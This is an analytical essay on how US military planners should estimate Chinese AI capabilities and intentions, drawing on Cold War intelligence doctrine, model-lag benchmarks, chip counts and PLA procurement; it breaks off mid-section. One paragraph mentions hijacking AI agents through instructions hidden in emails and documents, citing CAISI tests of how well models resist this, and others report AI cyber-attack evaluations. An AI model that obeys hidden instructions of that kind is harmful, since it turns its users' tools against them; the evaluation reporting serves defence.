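# Planning for China's Advanced AI: Worst-Case Capabilities and Stated Intentions in US Military Planning

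## What it means to plan against capabilities rather than intentions

Planning against capabilities means preparing for what a rival could do, whatever its government says it wants. The US Army adopted this as doctrine after the First World War, and American intelligence agencies carried it into the Cold War. The alternative is to work out what the rival is trying to achieve and prepare for that. Most planning mixes the two, and anyone in Washington preparing for Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much to rely on each.

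Suppose the US Navy has to decide this year whether to order a new defence for its ships against swarms of AI-guided Chinese drones. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that major weapon programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. A defence ordered in 2026 could easily arrive in the late 2030s and then serve for decades. Its software might arrive sooner, but the Navy would still be committed to it for years, because crews would train on it and other equipment would depend on it. Nobody knows who will govern China by the late 2030s or what they will want.

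Abbot Smith, a historian and senior estimator at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), also warned in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956) that national objectives change, sometimes without a change of government. Few people would have predicted that Tito, the Communist leader of Yugoslavia, would turn against Stalin, or that the United States would give up isolationism. Military commanders change their minds too. In *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith in the same issue, Kehm recalled an instructor at the Army's staff college who argued for planning on capabilities by citing the German general von Kluck. In one day during the First World War, von Kluck changed his mind four times and issued three different orders, so an officer who had correctly guessed his intention in the morning would have been wrong later that day.

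Capabilities change too, and a planner has to forecast them for the date of the fighting. In Kehm's example, the Normandy landings, the Germans could do far less against an invasion by June 1944 than Allied officers could have predicted in September 1943, because Italy had left the war, German units had gone elsewhere and the Allies had new equipment. But these were large physical changes, and Allied intelligence could follow them month by month. The case for planning against capabilities depends heavily on their changing more slowly and visibly than intentions do.

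### Capability, intention and the case to plan for

An invented rival with a growing drone force illustrates three terms. A *capability estimate* is a judgement, given as a range, of what a rival can do now or could do by a stated date. Analysts judge that by 2032 this rival could send between 200 and 1,000 self-coordinating drones at a group of ships. A *stated intention* is an aim that a government declares in plans, laws, speeches or diplomacy. The rival's defence ministry has published a plan that describes the drones as a coastal patrol. An *inferred intention* is an aim that observers deduce from a government's spending, organisation, forces and conduct. Foreign observers have watched the drones exercise far out at sea alongside missile units, and they conclude that the government wants to keep foreign warships out of a disputed strait.

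The *most likely case* is the combination of capability and intention that the evidence makes most probable, perhaps 400 drones that shadow and harass ships without attacking them. The *worst case* is the most dangerous combination that the evidence does not rule out, here a surprise attack by 1,000 drones. The worst case would not include 10,000 drones if the rival's factories cannot build that many by 2032. The *planning case* is the one a government builds its plans on. A navy with a limited budget might plan for an attack by 600 drones and leave room on deck for more launchers.

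All of these judgements can be sound at the same time, but some can quickly become outdated while others still hold. If a friendlier government took power next month, both intentions might change within a week, but the drones would still be in their hangars.

Worst-case planning also involves a guess about intentions. A thousand drones in a hangar harm nobody until someone decides to launch them. People who claim to plan on capabilities alone have usually assumed, often without noticing, that someone will make that decision.

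### Who estimates and who decides

Before the 1920s, US Army officers learned to estimate the enemy's mission and then deduce what the enemy would do. Critics thought this required too much clairvoyance. They also thought, according to Kehm, that it practically told officers to imagine the enemy's most damaging move and base the whole plan on it. Under the doctrine that replaced it, the intelligence officer lists what the enemy can do, and the commander tests each of his own options against every item on the list before choosing one. Where evidence allows, the intelligence officer also says how probable each enemy course of action is, a duty that Kehm complained people too often forgot.

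Planning on capabilities did not originally mean planning for the worst, although many people believe it does. Kehm described an officer, later a general, who taught his men to choose the course of action with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm considered this the old method under a new name, because the officer was assuming that the enemy would use that capability. The option most certain to succeed might also be the bloodiest, and a slightly riskier one might do the job sooner with fewer losses.

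Smith adapted the doctrine for presidents and cabinets. In the CIA journal he defined capabilities as courses of action within a foreign nation's power that would affect US security interests if carried out. The list is endless for any large country, so estimators drop the unimportant courses and, in a departure from strict military teaching, many of the improbable ones. They could call a course improbable if it served none of the nation's objectives, went against the political, moral or psychological pressures on its rulers, or would have ruinous consequences. For example, estimators did not mention a British conquest of Iceland, although Britain was capable of it.

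Smith wrote that an estimator should reject many capabilities as improbable but none as impossible, and that some are too important to leave out however unlikely they seem. He thought it highly improbable that Soviet leaders would deliberately run grave risks of war with the United States, yet no estimate on the Soviet Union would omit its ability to fight one. The estimator should end up with perhaps half a dozen alternatives and give the reasons for thinking each more or less likely. Policymakers were responsible for choosing among them as a basis for policy.

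Smith also wanted estimators to account for opposition. He distinguished a country's *gross* capability, which is what it could do if nobody resisted, from its *net* capability, which is what it could achieve against resistance. The estimate that China could send and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina was a gross one, because it left out whether anyone could stop them. Policymakers need the net estimate, but intelligence agencies could not work it out because they did not know US war plans. As a result, Smith noted, no national estimate gave the likely outcome of a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Kehm disliked the two labels because every capability depends on circumstances, but he agreed that the solution was for intelligence officers and planners to play war games together.

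The sharper disagreement was over whether the estimate should cover intentions at all. Colonel Sanford Kirtland argued in a 1954 Air War College thesis that it should, because the United States no longer had enough of an advantage to prepare for everything an enemy might do and so had to judge what the enemy would probably do. Kehm thought this reasoning was poor, since a weak army can also use a list of enemy capabilities, if only to find the least damaging option, but he largely accepted the conclusion. He proposed a separate paragraph on enemy intentions and the evidence for them. A reviewer of Kirtland's thesis in the CIA journal explained that the label matters because an estimator may believe he is using solid data on capabilities when he is really relying on speculation about intentions.

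In practice, intelligence officers did not always keep estimating separate from deciding. The system's main product was the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's Cold War work, found that the agencies drew up both most likely and worst-case judgements of Soviet power. Nobody directly asked which of them US policy should address. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case, because they believed an underestimate would do far more harm than an overestimate. A policymaker who received such an estimate could mistake an assumption chosen for planning for a finding about actual Soviet power.

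### The Pentagon's "capabilities-based planning"

In 2001 the Pentagon used a very similar name, "capabilities-based" planning, for a different idea. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, published that September, argued that the United States could not know which nation, coalition or non-state group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate how such an enemy would fight, for example by surprise and deception. Capabilities-based planning therefore meant building forces to counter ways of fighting, with less attention to who the enemy was or where the war took place. The officers in Kehm's account, by contrast, knew who the enemy was but were uncertain what he would do.

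The 2001 reform was a reaction to an older shortcut, which was to size forces against one or two very demanding scenarios. The Pentagon had done this for nearly four decades, Davis explained in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 monograph for the research institute RAND. It worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union was the rival, because forces able to meet such a large and varied threat could handle most others. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet Union with Iraq and North Korea and, to keep using the method, assumed that both had larger forces than seemed likely.

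Davis wanted planners to prepare for a wide range of circumstances within a budget that forces choices, while still considering actual threats. He called the usual contrast between "capabilities-based" and "threat-based" planning a red herring, and pointed out that no one seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise. He objected to relying on a single scenario with a fixed enemy, warning time and order of battle. His own list of scenarios included a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) identified the same problem and noted that the government had no official definition of capabilities-based planning.

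That vagueness left the idea open to criticism. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) argued that the 2001 review had abandoned identifying adversaries and countermeasures in advance, and had narrowed strategic thinking while claiming to broaden it. The criticism is fair to the 2001 wording, but it applies much less to Davis's version, which keeps the named enemies and varies the circumstances.

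The Pentagon has since changed its process for setting requirements again, through the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) (the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since 2025). Officials began to abolish the existing joint system and ordered that it be replaced with a yearly ranking of "Key Operational Problems" drawn from the National Defense Strategy and other guidance. The memo neither requires nor forbids naming a country in a problem. Planning for Chinese AI does name one, so it raises the questions that Smith and Kehm argued over, even when officials use the vocabulary of 2001.

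### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Kehm illustrated what an estimate of future strength might contain by listing the hydrogen bombs, rounds of atomic artillery, intercontinental bombers, army divisions and major warships that the Soviet Union could have by 1959. Analysts might get the numbers badly wrong, but they knew which kinds of weapons and forces they were counting.

It is less clear what to count with AI. Much of the concern is about *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given date, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Definitions of AGI vary so much that a forecast of it means little unless the forecaster defines the term. The military user here is the *People's Liberation Army* (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Analysts can count some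 of what a frontier model needs, such as chips and data centres. But the model itself is a set of files that its owner can copy and move over a network, and analysts cannot tell from a satellite photograph of a data centre whether the computers inside are doing commercial or military work.

Most of this software is also civilian. Companies develop it to sell, and the same skill that lets a model repair a bank's code can help it find weaknesses in a military network. An analyst who knows how good a Chinese company's best model is still has to judge whether the PLA can obtain it, adapt it and trust it in combat. The net capability is even harder to judge, because the usefulness of an AI tool for breaking into networks depends on the mistakes defenders make.

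Developers also release stronger models within months, so a ship defence that arrives in 2038 would face software many generations beyond anything an analyst can test today. This weakens the original case for planning against capabilities, which assumed that weapons change slowly and visibly while intentions change quickly and secretly. If Chinese leaders decided to give a civilian model to the PLA, the capability could change almost as quickly as the intention. Evidence about intentions then becomes more useful, but it also becomes easier to slip a guess about intentions into an estimate of capability, as the reviewer worried in 1956.

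Planning against China's AI is in some ways easier than planning against Soviet missiles was. Several leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and test, while Soviet missile designers never gave outsiders that kind of access. The Pentagon can also change its own software within months, so it can correct a mistake in code much sooner than a mistake in a ship's hull. Planners therefore have some reason to delay decisions where software lets them, and to reserve their most cautious assumptions for hardware.

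Planning follows a natural order, though planners will often have to return to an earlier step. They estimate what Chinese AI can do, as a range and for a stated date. They infer what the Chinese state intends from what it says and does, and they check how earlier worst-case estimates turned out before trusting a new one. Policymakers then choose the planning case and decide what to build, restrict or leave alone. They also have to allow for China's response, since measures that make one state safer can make another feel less safe and lead it to arm (the security dilemma). They revise the plan as the evidence changes, which with AI may happen several times in the years it takes to build a ship.

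## Estimating what Chinese AI can do

Public evidence on Chinese AI is strongest for the models Chinese companies release and weakest for how the PLA uses them. An estimate therefore starts with the released models, then covers the chips China has for training and running models, the unreleased models, and finally the systems soldiers use.

### The distance between the best models

Testers usually express the gap between Chinese and American AI in months. They test a new Chinese model and work out how long ago an American company released one about as good. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested up to then. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

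CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

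The results behind that average vary widely. On one set of contest mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, its model looked only about two months behind. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests deserve more weight. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, suggested that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentioned that testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger. CAISI ran the model itself.

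CAISI has a stake in the answer. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to its parent agency, NIST. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it staying roughly constant. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out this discrepancy and suggested that CAISI likely has a political agenda. But CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and its next finding was more favorable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, put a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai level with an American model released six months earlier.

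*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also let the models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as an Anthropic model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even at its release, so its lag on this test was more than seven months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so all of these results show gross capabilities in Smith's sense.

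In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, published a lag of four months, but this was the lag between the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Its rule was generous, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

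Epoch's open-weight lag doesn't directly measure China's lag, because both countries have both open and closed models. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, while Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Epoch's lag would shrink without any progress in China if an American company released a very strong open model, and would grow if Chinese companies kept improving their models but stopped publishing the best ones. In the spring of 2026 the distinction probably mattered little, since Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It could quickly matter more if Chinese developers decide to close their best models.

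The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. CAISI and UK AISI count back from the release of a Chinese model, when the lag is smallest. A four-month lag in June becomes a seven-month lag in September if no better Chinese model has appeared by then. Epoch's daily averaging avoids this problem.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a June comparison by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), shows GLM-5.2 scoring 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. On hacking, GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models of February 2026, but the April models that followed them brought some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had ever recorded.

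The latest estimates are a little worse for China. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag on hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. A fair range for the end of 2026 is four to nine months, with a central estimate of six or seven.

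### Chips

China can buy AI chips abroad, make its own, or rent time on chips in foreign data centres. An analyst estimates capability from a chip count by calculating how many arithmetic operations a developer can put into training a model. This total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed that programmers achieve in practice, and the time available.

Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. A company with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that run at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, could finish such a training run in about 17 days. Epoch estimates, with far less certainty, that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That run would take the same chips about four years. Yet the two models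 score nearly the same on Epoch's index, with 148 for Kimi K2.5 and 147 for Grok 4.

So a developer that follows six months behind may need only a small fraction of the leader's chips. Training methods improve in the meantime, and followers can use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A tenfold shortage of chips therefore doesn't mean that Chinese models must be ten times worse, or years behind. A shortage probably hurts more in work that these figures don't cover, such as running many experiments before the final training run and serving millions of customers afterwards.

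Running a trained model is cheap by military standards. At list prices, one long attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. These prices may not reflect the actual computing cost, but the PLA could clearly afford a great many attempts.

Chips made in China are harder to count than imported ones. An analyst has to start with what a factory could produce, subtract the defective chips, and discount the rest for lower speed and less mature software. A plant's announced capacity is therefore an upper limit on what Chinese developers can use. Ahmed lists still-maturing chip technology among the pressures on those developers, along with export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

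The shortage may affect the PLA less than it affects companies. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found no significant fall in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked bodies acquired after the United States tightened its export controls in 2022. The procurement notices it mentions date from 2022 and 2023, so they cannot show the effect of later controls. A simple explanation that fits the notices is that an army needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of users and can outbid civilian buyers for them.

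### Models that nobody has released

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but both countries also have models that outsiders can't. Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, if only for a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot's engineers must have been using the model before the launch.

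A correction for secrecy has to account for unreleased models in both countries. Suppose China's public models are *L* months behind America's, America's unreleased models are *a* months ahead of its released ones, and China's unreleased models are *b* months ahead of its released ones. The lag between the two countries' best models, released or not, is then *L* + *a* − *b*. If the public lag is seven months, and American companies are four months ahead of their own releases and Chinese companies one month, the true lag is ten months. If those last two numbers are swapped, it is four months. An analyst who worries about hidden Chinese models but ignores hidden American ones is assuming, without evidence, that *a* is zero.

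The US government is well placed to measure *a* because American developers cooperate with CAISI, which has tested versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. It has to guess *b*, but the chip count helps limit the guess. A secret Chinese project that had overtaken the United States would have nobody ahead of it to copy, so it would lose much of the advantage that lets followers manage with few chips. It would probably need a very large data centre, which would be hard to hide.

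### From models to the PLA

Contracts provide the most detailed public evidence of military use. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches, sorted them with language models and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including virtual-reality platforms, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as self-driving vehicles and language models.

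Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, from a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. There were 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (CSET's text gives 16), and their total value rose by 12.5 per cent. These figures cover only public contracts. Classified purchases almost certainly make the real total higher, by an amount that can't be estimated from the notices.

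The old defence industry still leads, with 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most contracts being state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. But of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that declared no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Some surely have undeclared ties to the state. Even so, the PLA can evidently buy from young commercial firms, which should shorten the time between a civilian advance and a military product.

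Tenders show what the PLA hopes to buy. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years and found that it wants AI in every domain of warfare, including software that advises commanders and algorithms that combine data from many sensors. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many of the requests set short deadlines that allow quick, fairly cheap trials. A military that runs many small trials learns quickly which ideas work, but most of the trials will never lead to fielded equipment.

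The PLA also has trouble with data, testing and trust. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few recordings of real combat to train or test models. The contracts in CSET's collection include systems for collecting and processing data and technology for testing AI. This suggests that the PLA is still building its capacity in these areas, although any military that adopts AI has to buy such systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese-language articles, shows that Chinese defence experts have raised similar doubts themselves.

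Commanders have good reason to hesitate before letting an AI agent handle orders or targets, because an enemy could hijack it by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it reads. When CAISI tested this kind of attack, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed models.

A lead in AI models is therefore not the same as a lead in military capability. An army still has to adapt a model to its own data, connect it to sensors and weapons, test it and train people to use it. A drone has to run its software on a chip too small for the largest models. The United States faces the same obstacles, and a seven-month lead matters little in a weapon programme that takes 12 years. The PLA could field a particular system first, even with models well behind those of the United States, if it tested and bought faster.

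### A worked estimate

Suppose a planner asks how good the PLA's AI tools for breaking into computer networks will be on 31 December 2027. An analyst can answer by adding two delays: how far Chinese models lag behind the best public American ones, and how long after a model's release PLA hackers start using it routinely. The figures below assume that the model lags measured in 2026 still hold a year later. The times to routine use are illustrative guesses.

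| | Low capability | Central | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of Chinese models | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Release to routine PLA use | 24 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Total delay | 33 months | 19 months | 6 months |
| PLA tools match the best public US model of | March 2025 | May 2026 | June 2027 |

The central estimate is already serious because the American models available to the public by May 2026 included GPT-5.5, one of the two models that accounted for the jumps UK AISI recorded that April.

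The high estimate depends mainly on the assumption that PLA hackers put a new model to use within two months. If they need a year, the high estimate drops to the level of the American frontier in August 2026, even with the shortest model lag. Two months is possible for hacking because a unit can download a model and run it on its own computers, though it would be unrealistic for a drone or a ship. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

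The four-month model lag in the high column is also plausible. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, and CAISI had noticed by November 2025 that the field was getting deeper. With so many companies trying, one may do much better than outsiders expect, as DeepSeek did in early 2025.

The table compares the PLA with public American models. To compare the PLA with US forces, the analyst would have to account for unreleased models on both sides and the Pentagon's own delay in deploying models. The high estimate is also not a worst case, because it leaves out what Chinese leaders would want to do with the tools.

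### Signs of a bad estimate

Some estimates rest on a single benchmark. Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, a first for a Chinese model, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a new debate over whether the United States could keep its lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the same model was far behind the leading American models when the British and American institutes tested it on offensive hacking. Both results can be right because the tests measure different skills. The hacking test is the relevant one for a planner concerned with hacking, but neither test provides evidence about drones.

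Other estimates count announcements as weapons. A tender shows only that the military wants a product, and even after a contract is signed, the product may arrive late, fail its trials or go unused. CSET's 2,857 notices can't be counted as 2,857 AI weapons because they include virtual-reality software and factory robots. Better evidence would be a named unit using the system in repeated exercises, preferably under conditions where it could fail. Spending totals are a weak substitute. An earlier CSET procurement study, from 2021, estimated that the PLA invested roughly as much in AI as the US military did, but it could not determine how AI would change the regional balance of power.

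A single number with no range should also arouse suspicion, particularly if it is a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent. A small percentage can represent months of progress. Epoch's average gap of 8 points is only about 5 per cent of the top score on its index, but OpenAI needed more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch also gave a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, so a planner can see how far off the figure might be.

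## Reading what the Chinese state intends

A planner cannot infer what Chinese leaders would do with hacking tools from an estimate of those tools alone. Judging their intentions involves two separate questions. The first is whether the Chinese state wants AGI and is *racing* for it, meaning that it directs resources to getting there first rather than following the frontier and spreading AI through its economy and forces. The second is whether the PLA aims to defeat American forces with AI, most likely in a war over Taiwan. Evidence on one question does not settle the other, because an army can build dangerous drone swarms with software far short of AGI, and a government could want AGI mainly for its factories and hospitals.

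### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions because no higher authority exists to protect them. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defended the more modest premise that great powers can never be confident a rival is peaceful. He applied it to the United States and China in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

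Rosato argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, even in a democracy, and that they can lie about them. He also doubts that outsiders can infer those plans from the kind of state it is. Historians who have read the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination, and a state that only wants security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. Rosato doesn't trust conduct either. Great powers seldom disarm, because disarming leaves them exposed, and the delegates at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Conduct can also mislead, since aggressive states sometimes act peaceful and peaceful states sometimes act tough to deter attackers. Even a correct reading of a state's intentions goes out of date when leaders, technology or alliances change.

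AI makes it even harder to tell defence from offence. A minefield and a bomber look different, but the same model can find a flaw in a network either to repair it or to break in.

The main reply to Rosato relies on the *costly signal*, an action that a hostile state would be unlikely to take because it would give up something it needs. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 points to any government. A government loses 1 point by giving a speech about peace, so peaceful and hostile governments will both give one, and the audience learns nothing. A peaceful government loses 6 points by scrapping its missile force, because it gives up some protection, but a hostile government loses 15, because it needed the missiles for its war. Only the peaceful one will scrap them. The signal fails if a hostile government can exploit trust so profitably that being trusted is worth 20 points to it. Kydd (2000) showed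 in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that, in general, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

The usual example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who accepted a missile treaty in 1987 that cut Soviet forces by more than American ones, and then withdrew his army from Afghanistan. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, has pointed out that an arms build-up can have the opposite effect and convince a rival that a state wants more than security. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied directly to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016).

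Rosato is most convincing about the distant future. Nothing Beijing does in 2026 can show what its leaders will want in 2038, when a ship defence ordered today might arrive. But a planner buying software for the next two years needs only a rough idea of what the present leaders intend, and costly signals can help with that. Rosato's argument also doesn't justify assuming the worst, because if Washington can't know Beijing's intentions, it can't know that they are hostile.

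### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

Yarhi-Milo (2013) studied which evidence governments used to judge a rival's intentions. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and US judgements of the Soviet Union under Carter (1977 to 1980) and in Reagan's second term (1985 to 1988). In each case she checked when people changed their minds about the rival and what reasons they gave.

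Political leaders rarely cited a rival's weapons as the reason for their view of its intentions. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military forces, although the Soviet Union was building them up. Leaders paid more attention to actions that involved risk or sacrifice for the rival, but they disagreed about what those actions meant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan convinced Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. None of Gorbachev's concessions reassured Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary.

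Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, although theorists class them as evidence that is easy to fake. Reagan came to regard Gorbachev as a friend. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, believed Hitler's private assurances despite a record of broken promises, and stopped believing him only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Carter took the invasion of Afghanistan partly as a personal betrayal, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at their summit six months earlier.

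Intelligence agencies relied on different evidence, inferring a state's aims from the number of forces it had. The American agencies that thought the Soviet Union was confident in its strength expected it to be more aggressive, while those that thought it weaker expected more moderate aims. Sometimes the reasoning was circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with China by assuming a secret AGI programme to explain where its chips have gone, and then citing the programme as evidence of ambition.

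Yarhi-Milo's study shows that a costly signal may not persuade the people it is meant for. In the survey experiments in *Price of Peace*, costly signals even pushed people's beliefs further apart. Yarhi-Milo's study can't show which kind of evidence is best, because she did not try to establish who had read the rival correctly and all her observers worked for Western democracies.

A planner can guard against some of this by asking, before interpreting a piece of evidence, how much faking it would have harmed China. Faking most speeches and diplomatic proposals would do China very little harm. Faking national plans would do more, because Chinese officials act on them, and faking spending or regulation would do the most.

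### Speeches and proposals

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Sceptic and a Believer over whether China was racing to AGI. The Sceptic quoted Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, saying that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismissed this as diplomatic rhetoric meant to reassure American policymakers. The Believer is right that the remark proves little, since a government that was racing would have good reason to say the same.

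Speeches to Chinese officials are somewhat better evidence, because the audience is supposed to act on them, but they can still support opposite readings. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, stresses that Xi urged his colleagues to win the advantage in AI and called for advances in basic theory. He treats the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes Xi's remarks at the same session about China's data, industrial system and large market, and about joining AI research to industry. Xi made both points, so the speech is consistent with both a race and a policy of spreading AI through the economy.

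China also gives up little by making proposals on governing AI. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. Such proposals can win China support among developing countries, and they would restrain American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

In its papers on military AI, China calls for restraint but offers little. In a 2021 position paper, it urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, but it proposed no inspections. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, China supported a ban on their use but not on their development. It also defined the weapons narrowly, counting only those that operate with no human control at any point and cannot be switched off once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by agreeing not to use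 it.

Talks between the two governments are also weak evidence of China's intentions for now. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks. Agreeing to talk requires China to give up little, though the talks might later produce commitments that require more.

CSET has described four ways a government might send a costly signal about AI. It can *tie its hands* with public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. It can incur *sunk costs* at the start, for example by requiring companies to license their algorithms. *Instalment costs* come later, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips. *Reducible costs* are incurred at the start but can be earned back, as with research on interpretable models. China's diplomacy consists mostly of vague public commitments. An offer to let foreign inspectors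 count the chips in its largest data centres would be far more informative, because a government hiding an AGI project would risk exposing it by making such an offer.

### National plans and a disputed word

Ministries, provinces and state banks take their instructions from national plans, so a plan written to mislead foreigners would also mislead the people who have to carry it out. That makes the plans better evidence of what the state intends than its diplomacy. But they are hard to interpret, in large part because the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is ambiguous. Chinese writers use it for both AGI and general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task.

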